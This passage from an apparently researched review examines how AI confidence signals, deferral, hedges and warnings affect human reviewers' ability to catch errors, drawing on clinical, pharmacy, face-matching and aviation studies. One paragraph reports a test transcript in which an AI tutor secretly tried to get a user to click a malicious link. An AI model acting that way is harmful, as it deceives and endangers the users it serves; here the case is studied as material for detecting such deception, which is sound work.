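The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the trained model's AUROC on the hardest set was 0.51, barely better than chance. If the model had answered all of those questions, it would have been right on about 23% of them. If it withheld answers roughly at random, about 8 right recommendations would have remained alongside the 25 wrong ones. A doctor would have received much less bad advice, but about three quarters of the remaining advice would still have been wrong.

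The system can also hold back its advice until the person has decided. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one condition, participants first decided alone. They saw the software's verdict only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their answer. Whether the verdict appeared depended on this difference and not on the software's confidence, but the design raises the same question of what people learn when no advice appears.

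The software was right 92.5% of the time. Participants who saw its verdict only after a disagreement were right 93.17% of the time, not significantly more often than when the verdict was always on screen. They accepted a wrong verdict less often, in 0.9% of decisions compared with 2.12% when it was always visible. But in another 1.92% of decisions, the participant and the software made the same mistake, so no verdict appeared and the participant had no chance to reconsider. Altogether, participants shared the software's mistakes more often when its verdict appeared only after a disagreement.

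Letting people ask for advice did not help either. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants asked for the software's verdict on about 27% of face pairs, and their overall accuracy was not significantly different from when they always saw it.

Critics of selective advice can point out that silence also conveys information. Participants in the face-matching experiment knew that advice would appear only after a disagreement, so they could infer from silence that the software agreed with them. This reassurance was usually justified. The reported rates imply that silence followed about 85% of first decisions, and that about 98% of those decisions were right. The reassurance was false only when the participant and the software had made the same mistake, which is also when the participant most needed a warning.

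In the medical simulation, by contrast, silence would mean that the model was unsure. A doctor who used both kinds of system could mistake doubt for approval. A designer could prevent this by replacing the silence with a message such as "no advice because confidence is low". But that message would itself be an uncertainty signal, and so is a referral if the reviewer knows that the system sends over only doubtful cases. Deferral therefore reduces how much reviewers have to interpret but doesn't eliminate it.

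### Errors that the system is confident about

Even a score that discriminates well can let many errors past the threshold. Senoglu and colleagues also simulated ordinary deferral to a clinician. On the questions most like its training data, MedGemma's AUROC was 0.93. At a low threshold, it sent 10.6% of cases to the clinician, and more than nine in ten of those were errors. But they made up only 49.8% of all its errors, so about 98 errors in every 1,000 cases would not reach the clinician. A higher threshold would catch more errors but give the clinician more cases to review.

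The system can also be confident because it has answered the wrong question. Xu and colleagues tried splitting each item into smaller questions and asking people only the ones on which the AI's confidence was below 0.8. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split this item into ten questions about gardening, the supposed subject of the conversation, and none were about whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. The method gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception transcripts in the low-confidence test set.

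Defenders of deferral can reply that these errors matter only to the extent that people would have caught them. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* shows how much difference this can make. The AI in this Norwegian study scored exams by how likely they were to be negative, so the study again tests selection by risk, but the same reasoning applies. If the 70% of exams that the AI rated safest had been counted as normal, they would have included 732 cancers.

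Of those, 625 were *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. Two radiologists had already read those exams without finding them. Leaving the exams to the AI would therefore have added at most 107 undetected cancers, the ones the radiologists did find, or about one for every 6,700 exams they no longer had to read. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they would do with the time. Both radiologists had rated 12 of the 107 as suspicious, so not all of them were hard for people to see.

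A second reply is to check some of the cases the AI is confident about. Verboom suggests that radiologists might review the women the AI flags for recall, as well as the exams it is unsure about. That would prevent some needless recalls, but it would not find a cancer that the AI had confidently called normal.

Reviewers could find such errors by checking a random sample of the confident cases, but they would catch fewer errors overall. In the 1,000-output example, a reviewer could spend 40 of the 200 checks on unflagged outputs. On average, those checks would find 2 errors instead of the 12 they would have found among the flagged outputs, so the total would fall from 60 to 50. The designer would learn how often confident outputs are wrong, which they can't learn from the deferred cases. A reliable estimate would take several batches, because 40 checks at a 5% error rate find no errors about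 13% of the time.

### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Deferral also gives reviewers harder cases. The fact-checkers' majority verdicts were right on about 82% of the sentences above the threshold but only 71% of those below it. A designer who assumed that people would keep their average accuracy of 80.6% on the deferred sentences would have expected almost twice the actual gain.

Reviewers used to seeing every kind of case may also need to reject outputs more readily, because errors are more common among deferred cases. A steady supply of difficult cases could be more tiring and might leave reviewers with less sense of what a normal case looks like. Neither the Dutch mammogram study nor the medical simulation could test these effects, because no one in either worked through a set of deferred cases.

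Supporters of this view can reply that people only need to be more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive, even if they are less accurate than usual. The fact-checkers met this standard, but the participants who faced GPT-5-mini's least confident items did not. A designer can check whether reviewers meet it by testing them on a sample of deferred cases before relying on them.

Confidence may not be the best way to choose which cases go to people. Xu and colleagues read the items on which people and the AI disagreed and found that the two tended to make different kinds of mistakes. In one set of deception transcripts, people noticed when an assistant was steering the conversation to obtain someone's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. Among the factual questions, all 12 that people got right and the AI got wrong could be answered by looking up a single fact. Routing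 by the type of question might therefore find more of the AI's mistakes than routing by its confidence, but these patterns come from small numbers of items, and nobody has yet tested such a rule on new ones.

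## What reviewers miss when the signal is absent

Reviewers who use an AI system's confidence to find errors should miss more of them when the system stops showing it, while reviewers who ignore or misread it should find about as many as before. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same AI advice, showing only one group how uncertain the advice is, and counting the errors each group misses. McGuirl and Sarter made a similar comparison in their icing experiment, but their pilots could notice a bad decision going wrong and reverse it. Many reviewers of AI output just accept or reject it, as the pharmacists in a more recent trial did.

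### Pharmacists checking prescriptions

Before a patient receives a prescription, a pharmacist checks that the bottle contains the right pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 licensed US pharmacists do this online by comparing a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image. Each pharmacist made 100 checks with AI help and 100 without.

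The AI was a neural network that identified the pills in the photograph. Fifteen pharmacists saw only whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the AI's predicted probabilities. The network produced the histogram by analysing each image 50 times with different parts randomly switched off. The more the 50 results differed, the less certain the prediction was.

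The network normally identifies more than 98% of images correctly, but the researchers chose images on which it was right only 79% of the time, so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. Of the 100 bottles each pharmacist checked with the AI's help, 24 contained the wrong drug. The table shows how often the two groups made the right decision.

| Drug in the bottle | AI's advice | Checks per group | Right decisions without histogram | Right decisions with histogram |
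|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong | Reject | 330 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right | Accept | 900 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject | 240 | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The first row tests over-reliance most directly, because the AI had approved the wrong drug. Pharmacists caught the error in 25 of 30 decisions with the histogram and 23 of 30 without it. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against this kind of bad advice, but the AI approved only two wrong drugs, and just 15 people in each group reviewed them.

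A difference of two catches could easily be chance. Even if all 60 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14 percentage points worse with the histogram to 27 points better. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would require about 560 such decisions per group. Everyone also judged the same two bottles, so the result may depend on how those pills looked.

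The second row, where the AI correctly advised rejecting a wrong drug, gives better evidence. Judging from the percentages, pharmacists overruled this advice and accepted the drug 27 times without the histogram and 13 times with it. Across both rows, the group without the histogram accepted 34 of 360 wrong drugs, and the group with it accepted 18. Removing the signal may have nearly doubled the number of missed errors. But 14 of the 16 extra misses happened when pharmacists overruled correct advice, so over-reliance was not the main reason.

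The histogram also seems to have helped when the AI wrongly advised rejecting the right drug. Pharmacists followed that advice 45 times without the histogram and 33 times with it. When the AI advised rejection, pharmacists with the histogram rejected fewer right drugs and accepted fewer wrong ones, which suggests it helped them tell the AI's correct warnings from its incorrect ones. If the histogram had only made them more suspicious of the drugs, they would have caught more wrong drugs but also rejected more right ones.

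When the AI correctly approved a bottle, pharmacists needlessly rejected 53 of 900 with the histogram, compared with 7 without it. With no AI help, they accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles, about the same as with the histogram. This comparison is rough because the unaided checks used different images, but it suggests that the AI's approval reassured pharmacists only when they could not see its uncertainty.

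Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more cautious whatever the AI advised. This explanation fits the first three rows of the table but not the last, where pharmacists who saw the histogram were more willing to accept the drug.

Across all the aided checks, the two groups were about equally good at telling wrong drugs from right ones, with a d′ of about 3.1 with the histogram and 3.0 without it. The response criterion, c, differed more. It was 0.19 without the histogram and −0.10 with it, which means that pharmacists who saw the histogram needed less evidence to reject a bottle. These figures combine different people and situations, so they are only a summary, but they suggest that most of the overall reduction in misses came from greater readiness to reject. The histogram may still have improved judgement when the AI advised rejection.

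### Whether the extra catches are worth the extra checks

The pharmacists who saw the histogram missed 16 fewer wrong drugs but rejected 34 more correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly lower (93.1% versus 94.2%). They still did better if missing a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as rechecking a bottle, and it is surely much worse than that.

The balance would be different in a real pharmacy, where far fewer than 24% of bottles contain the wrong drug. Suppose that 1% do, that the AI's advice is always right, and that pharmacists respond to it as they did in the trial. In every 10,000 prescriptions, pharmacists would catch about 4 more wrong drugs with the histogram, but they would also reject about 500 more right ones. A miss would have to be about 120 times as bad as a needless rejection to justify showing the histogram.

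Lester and colleagues report that the average US community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week. On the same assumptions, it would make about 60 extra needless rejections a week and catch one extra wrong drug every two weeks. The researchers think the additional checks are worthwhile, because the wrong drug can seriously harm or kill a patient. But pharmacists who faced that many false alarms might not keep responding as they did in a study that took about an hour.

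Pharmacists who saw the histogram decided faster on average in all four situations, by between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds, so taking longer over each bottle does not explain why they caught more wrong drugs. They were younger, averaging 36 years old compared with 43, and only one of them had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. Differences like these can arise by chance when researchers divide 30 people at random, and they might explain some of the difference in speed or accuracy.

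The trial somewhat supports the view that reviewers miss more errors without an uncertainty signal. It gives much less support to the more specific claim that the signal stops them from accepting an AI's mistakes, because the AI made so few such mistakes.

### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

Two other studies show how physicians respond to wrong AI output. Neither varied the uncertainty signal, so they can't show whether physicians would have caught more errors if they had seen such a signal.

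In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They could consult conventional resources and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but did not have to use the AI's advice. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

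Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The planted errors probably did more harm than that average suggests, because they affected only half the cases. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when all the advice was unchanged and 76.1% when half the cases had errors in the advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those fell to about 62%, and physicians still often reached the right diagnosis despite bad advice.

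Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the drop is the ordinary effect of bad information. A physician who received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook might have done just as badly. Researchers would have to give some physicians identical advice from a different source to separate the two explanations. The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none.

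The objection does not change what happened to the diagnoses, but it does affect what a warning would have to do. If physicians defer to AI because it is AI, more general scepticism might help, but if they are just using the information they have, they need to know which of the six recommendations to doubt. A perfect signal might have recovered most of the 14 points, but only if the physicians could have diagnosed the altered cases well without the AI's help.

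### Learning from results when there is no signal

A reviewer who cannot see an AI system's doubt might still learn from experience when to distrust it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians whose AI system was always misleading in the same way. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The physicians read that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. They decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

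The AI's labels were useless, because the chance of recovery was 70% with the drug and 20% without it, whatever a patient's label. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

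Because physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who looked only at these recovery rates would have thought the labels were right. To discover that the labels were wrong, physicians had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. The average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison.

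A second experiment, with 118 physicians, removed this source of confusion. In it, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so treating one group more often did not raise its recovery rate. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer for both was zero.

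These results suggest that reviewers cannot rely on experience to replace a missing signal even when they get immediate feedback, and many reviewers get much less feedback.

But the task was artificial, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. They probably assumed someone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians might have paid more attention to the recoveries if they had known the AI was experimental. Telling them this would have been a disclaimer, since it would have applied equally to every patient, but it might have been enough here because all the labels were equally uninformative.

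### The 737 MAX alert that did not work

Two aircraft accidents show what can happen when people do not know that a signal is missing. Neither involved AI, and accidents have no comparison group, but investigators examined in detail what the people involved could and could not see.

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. An automatic system called MCAS could push the nose down when the angle seemed too high, but it relied on only one of the sensors. A message reading "AOA DISAGREE" was supposed to appear if the sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It would warn people that they could not trust both sensors, though it would not show which one was wrong.

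The message did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the fault to a 2015 software change. The change fixed a different problem but also limited the message to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack dial, and Boeing tested and accepted the software without noticing this limit.

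Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after the aircraft entered service, and decided to postpone the repair until 2020. One employee wanted to send pilots a bulletin about "what they may be missing". Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. A manual it supplied to the Indonesian airline Lion Air in August 2018 still described the message as working.

The manual made the missing message more dangerous. Pilots can ignore an alert's silence if they know the alert is broken, but if they think it works, they have reason to take the silence as evidence that the sensors agree. Alarm research calls this reliance, and Boeing had left pilots with a reason for it that was no longer justified.

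In October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the pilots on the flight to Jakarta received warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight to warn of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped MCAS from doing this by switching off the motor it used, and continued to Jakarta.

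After landing, the captain recorded the speed and altitude warnings and a third warning light in the aircraft's log, but left out the shaking column and the use of the cut-off switches. An engineer worked through the procedure for an altitude disagreement and released the aircraft. The procedure for an "AOA DISAGREE" message required a test of the angle-of-attack values, but the procedures for altitude and speed disagreements did not. The aircraft took off the next morning with the same faulty sensor and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

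KNKT concludes that the crew would most likely have recorded the message if it had appeared, and that the procedure for that message would have revealed the faulty sensor. Boeing (2019), however, said the message provided "supplemental information only" and that pilots already had all the information they needed to fly safely. Boeing reviewed the issue internally before and after the crash and found both times that the missing message did not affect safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration did not consider the message critical to safety either.

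Much of this disagreement comes from having different people in mind. Boeing was mainly considering pilots, and the message did not require any particular action from them. The pilots on the last flight were already dealing with several warnings, so another might not have helped them, although KNKT thinks its absence made the problem harder to diagnose. The engineer in Jakarta had to decide which tests to run before the aircraft flew again, and a message that led to the right test could have been very useful, even if it was of little use to the pilots. Boeing itself told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the message would help people understand the effects of an undetected sensor failure.

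Even if the message had appeared, it might not have reached the engineer, since the captain left other important symptoms out of the log. But all three problems the captain did record had appeared as cockpit messages or lights, as "AOA DISAGREE" would have, so KNKT's conclusion is plausible, though not certain.

The missing message was only one of many causes. KNKT's list of contributing factors, as published by Medcom.id, also includes the design of MCAS and the lack of guidance for pilots. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues*, investigators named nine factors and said that the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent. The case shows that a missing signal can lead a reviewer to check the wrong thing, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates the flights on which a missing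 alert made no difference.

### The stall warning on Air France 447

In June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its speed readings became unreliable. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, says ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly the aircraft by hand. Their control inputs led to a stall, which the crew never diagnosed. A little over four minutes after the speed readings failed, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

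A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but the pilots never mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the stall was so deep that the measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots. Below that speed, the aircraft's computers treated the angle of attack measurements that the warning depended on as invalid.

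The stall warning's silence meant that the computers had no valid measurement, but a pilot could easily have taken it to mean that the stall was over. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack directly, so the pilots could not check. The captain, who had been out of the cockpit, returned at about the time the warning stopped and had to work out what was happening without the clearest sign of a stall.

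The same design could also have misled a pilot who started to recover correctly. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but if that raised the measured speed above 60 knots, the warning could start again and make the recovery seem to be causing the problem.

The uncertainty signal missing here was a message that the stall warning no longer had valid data. The stall warning itself signals danger to the aircraft, not uncertainty. The computers had already rejected the measurements, so this was a case of suppressed uncertainty. An AI system could mislead a reviewer in the same way if it shows no warning when its error detector has failed.

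The accident is weak evidence that the crew missed the stall because the warning stopped, since they had already failed to respond while it was sounding. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of BEA's findings, the crew either believed the warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign that it was flying too fast. That is at least as consistent with people disregarding signals as with people suffering when signals disappear. Flying magazine reports that BEA linked the accident mainly to the crew's training and expectations, but also recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

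## What reviewers miss when doubt is constant or inaccurate

An AI system that expresses doubt can still leave reviewers with little idea where its errors are. It might attach the same warning to everything, raise so many alerts that most are false, or give confidence scores that don't match how often it is wrong.

### General warnings about AI error

A general warning can't help a reviewer choose which outputs to check, but it might persuade them to check more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants sorted images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they contained more dark cells or more light ones. For the first 60 samples, most participants also saw an AI recommendation, which was wrong for the ten samples with one particular 60:40 mix of colours and right for the other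 50. Participants then sorted another 25 samples without the AI to show whether they had picked up its bias.

In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a vaguer warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but got no help from the AI.

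The table shows how often, on average, participants rejected the AI's wrong recommendations, and how often they rejected its right ones on samples with an equally close mix of colours. The last two columns are calculated from those averages.

| Experiment | What participants read | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 71% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.55 |
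| 1 | 80% correct | 80% | 6% | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 87% | 7% | 2.6 | 0.18 |
| 2 | No warning | 70% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | General warning | 83% | 6% | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | No warning | 65% | 3% | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | General warning | 68% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.59 |

Warned participants rejected more bad advice in all three experiments, but the general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment and almost none in the third, while people had the AI's help. Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. The students who read "20% wrong" rejected more bad advice than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not significant.

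The warning did little to protect people in the third experiment. On samples where the AI's help was misleading, participants who had that help misclassified 32% if they had read the warning and 35% if they had not, while the unaided group misclassified only 4%. Over all 60 samples, unaided participants made about two mistakes each, and participants in both aided groups made about four.

The warning may have done more to stop people from carrying the AI's bias into their own later decisions. After the AI was gone, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the kind of samples it had got wrong, compared with 15% for people who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI's help. Vicente and Matute point out that only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unaided one. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each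 other, so this is weaker evidence for the warning than it sounds. The second experiment gives better support. Later error rates were about 14% with a warning and 28% without one, and the overall effect was significant.

In all three experiments, the response criterion, c, was lower after a warning. A lower criterion cannot easily explain the whole effect, because it should have made people reject more correct advice than they did. For the students who read "20% wrong", it should have raised the rejection of correct advice in the table from 5% to about 14%, but the rate was only 7%. Sensitivity, d′, also rose in the first two experiments but fell slightly in the third, so the data are only weak evidence of better sensitivity. These figures are also averages over people who behaved very differently, which can distort d′.

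A warning could improve sensitivity in this task without giving any information about particular outputs, because the samples were easy to judge and anyone who looked carefully was nearly always right. If the warning persuaded some participants to look instead of copying the recommendation, they would have caught more of the AI's errors without rejecting much good advice. A lawyer who needs half an hour to find a mistake in a contract summary may not benefit in the same way.

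Knowing how often the AI was wrong did not keep people from accepting its bad advice either. The students who read nothing about its accuracy later estimated that 22% of its recommendations had been wrong. This was closer to the true figure of 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet of the three groups, these students had accepted the largest amount of bad advice.

Participants read these warnings once, just before they started. The medical disclaimers that some AI systems have largely dropped appeared with individual answers. There, they could remind readers at the right moment or become so familiar that nobody noticed them. The Deusto experiments can't show which is more likely.

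### Hedges placed at random

A system can also hedge in the answer itself, whether or not the answer is likely to be wrong. An earlier experiment found that hedging improved people's accuracy, but *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites it as finding that people accepted fewer answers without becoming more accurate.

That study, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions, and could also follow its links or search the internet. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A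 fourth group had no AI.

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI, from 80.9% to 74.8%, and significantly raised accuracy, from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects in the same directions. Participants without AI were right 74.2% of the time, slightly more often than any group that had it.

The description by Poelitz and colleagues better fits a narrower comparison, between hedged and plain answers within the group that saw impersonal hedges. People in that group agreed with hedged answers significantly less often than with plain ones (70.9% against 84.7%), and were right about equally often on both. This comparison shows how people treat hedged answers, while comparing groups shows what happens when a system starts hedging some of its answers.

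In the first-person group, the hedges seem to have changed only the criterion, c. When the AI was wrong, participants rejected 44% of its plain answers and 52% of its hedged ones. When it was right, they rejected 8% of its plain answers and 11% of its hedged ones. d′ is about 1.3 for both plain and hedged answers, while c falls from 0.79 to 0.59 with hedging. This makes sense because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. With impersonal hedges, c fell further and d′ dropped from 1.2 to 0.9.

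The difference between groups looks more like an improvement in sensitivity. People who never saw a hedge rejected only 33% of the AI's wrong answers. People in the first-person group rejected 44% of even the unhedged wrong answers, and they rejected slightly fewer right answers too. Perhaps seeing the AI express doubt on some questions made them more careful with all of them. They reported searching the internet more often for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, but they did not search significantly more overall than people who saw no hedges.

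The gain in accuracy also depended on how often the AI was wrong. When half of a system's answers are wrong and people accept most answers, almost anything that makes them reject more will help. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that people respond to hedged and plain answers as the first-person group did. Hedging every answer would lead them to catch about 8 more errors but also reject about 27 more right answers, so their accuracy would fall from about 87% to 85%. Hedging would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

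The wording used to express confidence or doubt also affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still agreed with about 73% of answers that began with a first-person hedge. The tasks were different, so the figures don't conflict, but they suggest that a developer who adds a hedge to every answer can't predict its effect without testing the exact words on the system's users.

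### When most alarms are false

Even a signal that varies can indicate doubt too often. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four laboratory experiments with 256 participants on how people respond to unreliable alarms. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant much like the one in the likelihood alarm experiments. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers but also went off for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty.

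In the first experiment, 56 students decided whether to repair each container but had no way to check the alarm. When 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, most students responded to nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was often a sensible choice, because participants again lost as many points for an unnecessary repair as for a missed fault. When half the alarms are true, ignoring all of them scores about the same as responding to all of them. Out of 100 containers, someone who ignores every alarm lets about 33 faulty ones through, while someone who responds to every alarm lets only 7 through but repairs 27 good ones.

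These students had no information to distinguish true alarms from false ones, so they could only change their criterion for repairing a container. To let fewer faults through, they had to repair more good containers.

In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against the underlying data, which took time away from another task, and they ignored far fewer alarms. Manzey and colleagues found the same in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, the researchers added another task, expecting participants to check less often, and the extra workload did affect how participants responded to alarms.

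Reviewers can usually check AI output, so the first experiment probably exaggerates how many flags they would ignore. But if the reviewer in the earlier example had no time to open the 200 flagged outputs, even those useful flags would leave them to choose between rejecting 140 good outputs and accepting 60 bad ones. Reviewers who get more flags than they can check may therefore ignore them, as people did in the first experiment.

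False alarms and missed dangers also affect people in different ways. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with an aid meant to warn them of collisions. The aid was prone either to false alarms or to misses, and the researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. People followed the alerts less often when the aid was prone to false alarms, and they relied less on its silence when it was prone to misses. Their trust in the aid fell by a similar amount in both cases.

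Forcing an AI system to express uncertainty would mostly produce false alarms, and suppressing its uncertainty would mostly produce misses. If the drone result carries over, reviewers' trust would be low in both cases, so a developer who only surveyed them about trust could not tell the two problems apart. The result shows that misses harm people's reliance on silence more than false alarms do, but false alarms may harm it too.

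### Hedges on the wrong answers

The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of misplaced doubt. They used recorded conversations in which one person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place but could not see what it did. The 210 participants read parts of these conversations and decided whether to accept the AI's latest move or intervene. The AI chose the right piece only about 36% of the time.

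Participants saw one of several versions of the AI's messages. The original often just repeated the instruction. Another version added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. Two more also added hedges to some of the descriptions. In one, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. In the other, a hedge appeared whenever the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty passed a threshold.

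| Message | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 79% | 0.0 | 0.79 |
| With description | 57% | 79% | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| With description and hedges only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| With description and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 0.3 | 0.13 |

The values of d′ and c are again calculated from the averages. Both sets of hedges lowered the criterion to almost the same level, so people became about equally ready to reject moves. But they told right moves from wrong ones much better when the hedges were accurate. A reviewer's general level of suspicion is therefore a poor guide to whether an uncertainty signal is working.

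The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors, with an AUROC of about 0.55. It led to hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so about 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. People accepted the hedged right moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. They accepted wrong moves without a hedge slightly more often than with descriptions alone (62% against 56%), which is consistent with people taking the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

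Some participants in this experiment saw the same descriptions without hedges, which allows a comparison between inaccurate doubt and no doubt. They distinguished right from wrong moves somewhat better than participants who saw poorly placed hedges, but the difference was not significant. Participants who saw poorly placed hedges did significantly worse than those who saw accurate ones. Inaccurate doubt therefore had no clear benefit and may have done some harm.

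The descriptions told participants which piece the AI had placed, so participants could compare it with the instruction. The descriptions alone reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 percentage points, without making the AI sound less confident. When a developer can't produce a good uncertainty signal, giving reviewers something they can check may help more than making the system sound doubtful.

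### Confidence labels that point the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026 AAAI conference on AI) tested what people do when a system's stated confidence is wrong. In the study, 184 people worked through 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each one, they chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles.

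On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the answer, with high confidence for a right answer and low confidence for a wrong one. On seven, the label was reversed, and the other five had medium confidence. After people saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points when it did not (0 to 4). People in a pilot study solved about 26% of the puzzles by themselves, so a 20-point gain from that starting point would mean solving about three quarters more puzzles.

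Fregosi and colleagues call a label "calibrated" if it matched whether that one answer was right, and "miscalibrated" if it didn't. The sets of puzzles therefore differed in something closer to discrimination than calibration. The "calibrated" labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and the "miscalibrated" labels ranked them in reverse.

The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a system's scores are too high but still in the right order. The reversed labels were more like the flags in the earlier example that drew the reviewer away from the errors.

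Misplaced doubt seems to have done at least as much harm as misplaced confidence. Fregosi and colleagues compared how often people made a harmful choice with how often they made the corresponding good one, using a ratio that is above 1 when the harmful choice is more common. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong but highly confident, the ratio was 0.46, so they usually kept their answer. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right but had low confidence, the ratio was 6.29, so they usually refused the correction. When the AI was highly confident in the same situation, the ratio was only 0.54, so they usually accepted it. Making a system sound unsure about everything, to be safe, could therefore lead reviewers to reject many corrections they would otherwise accept.

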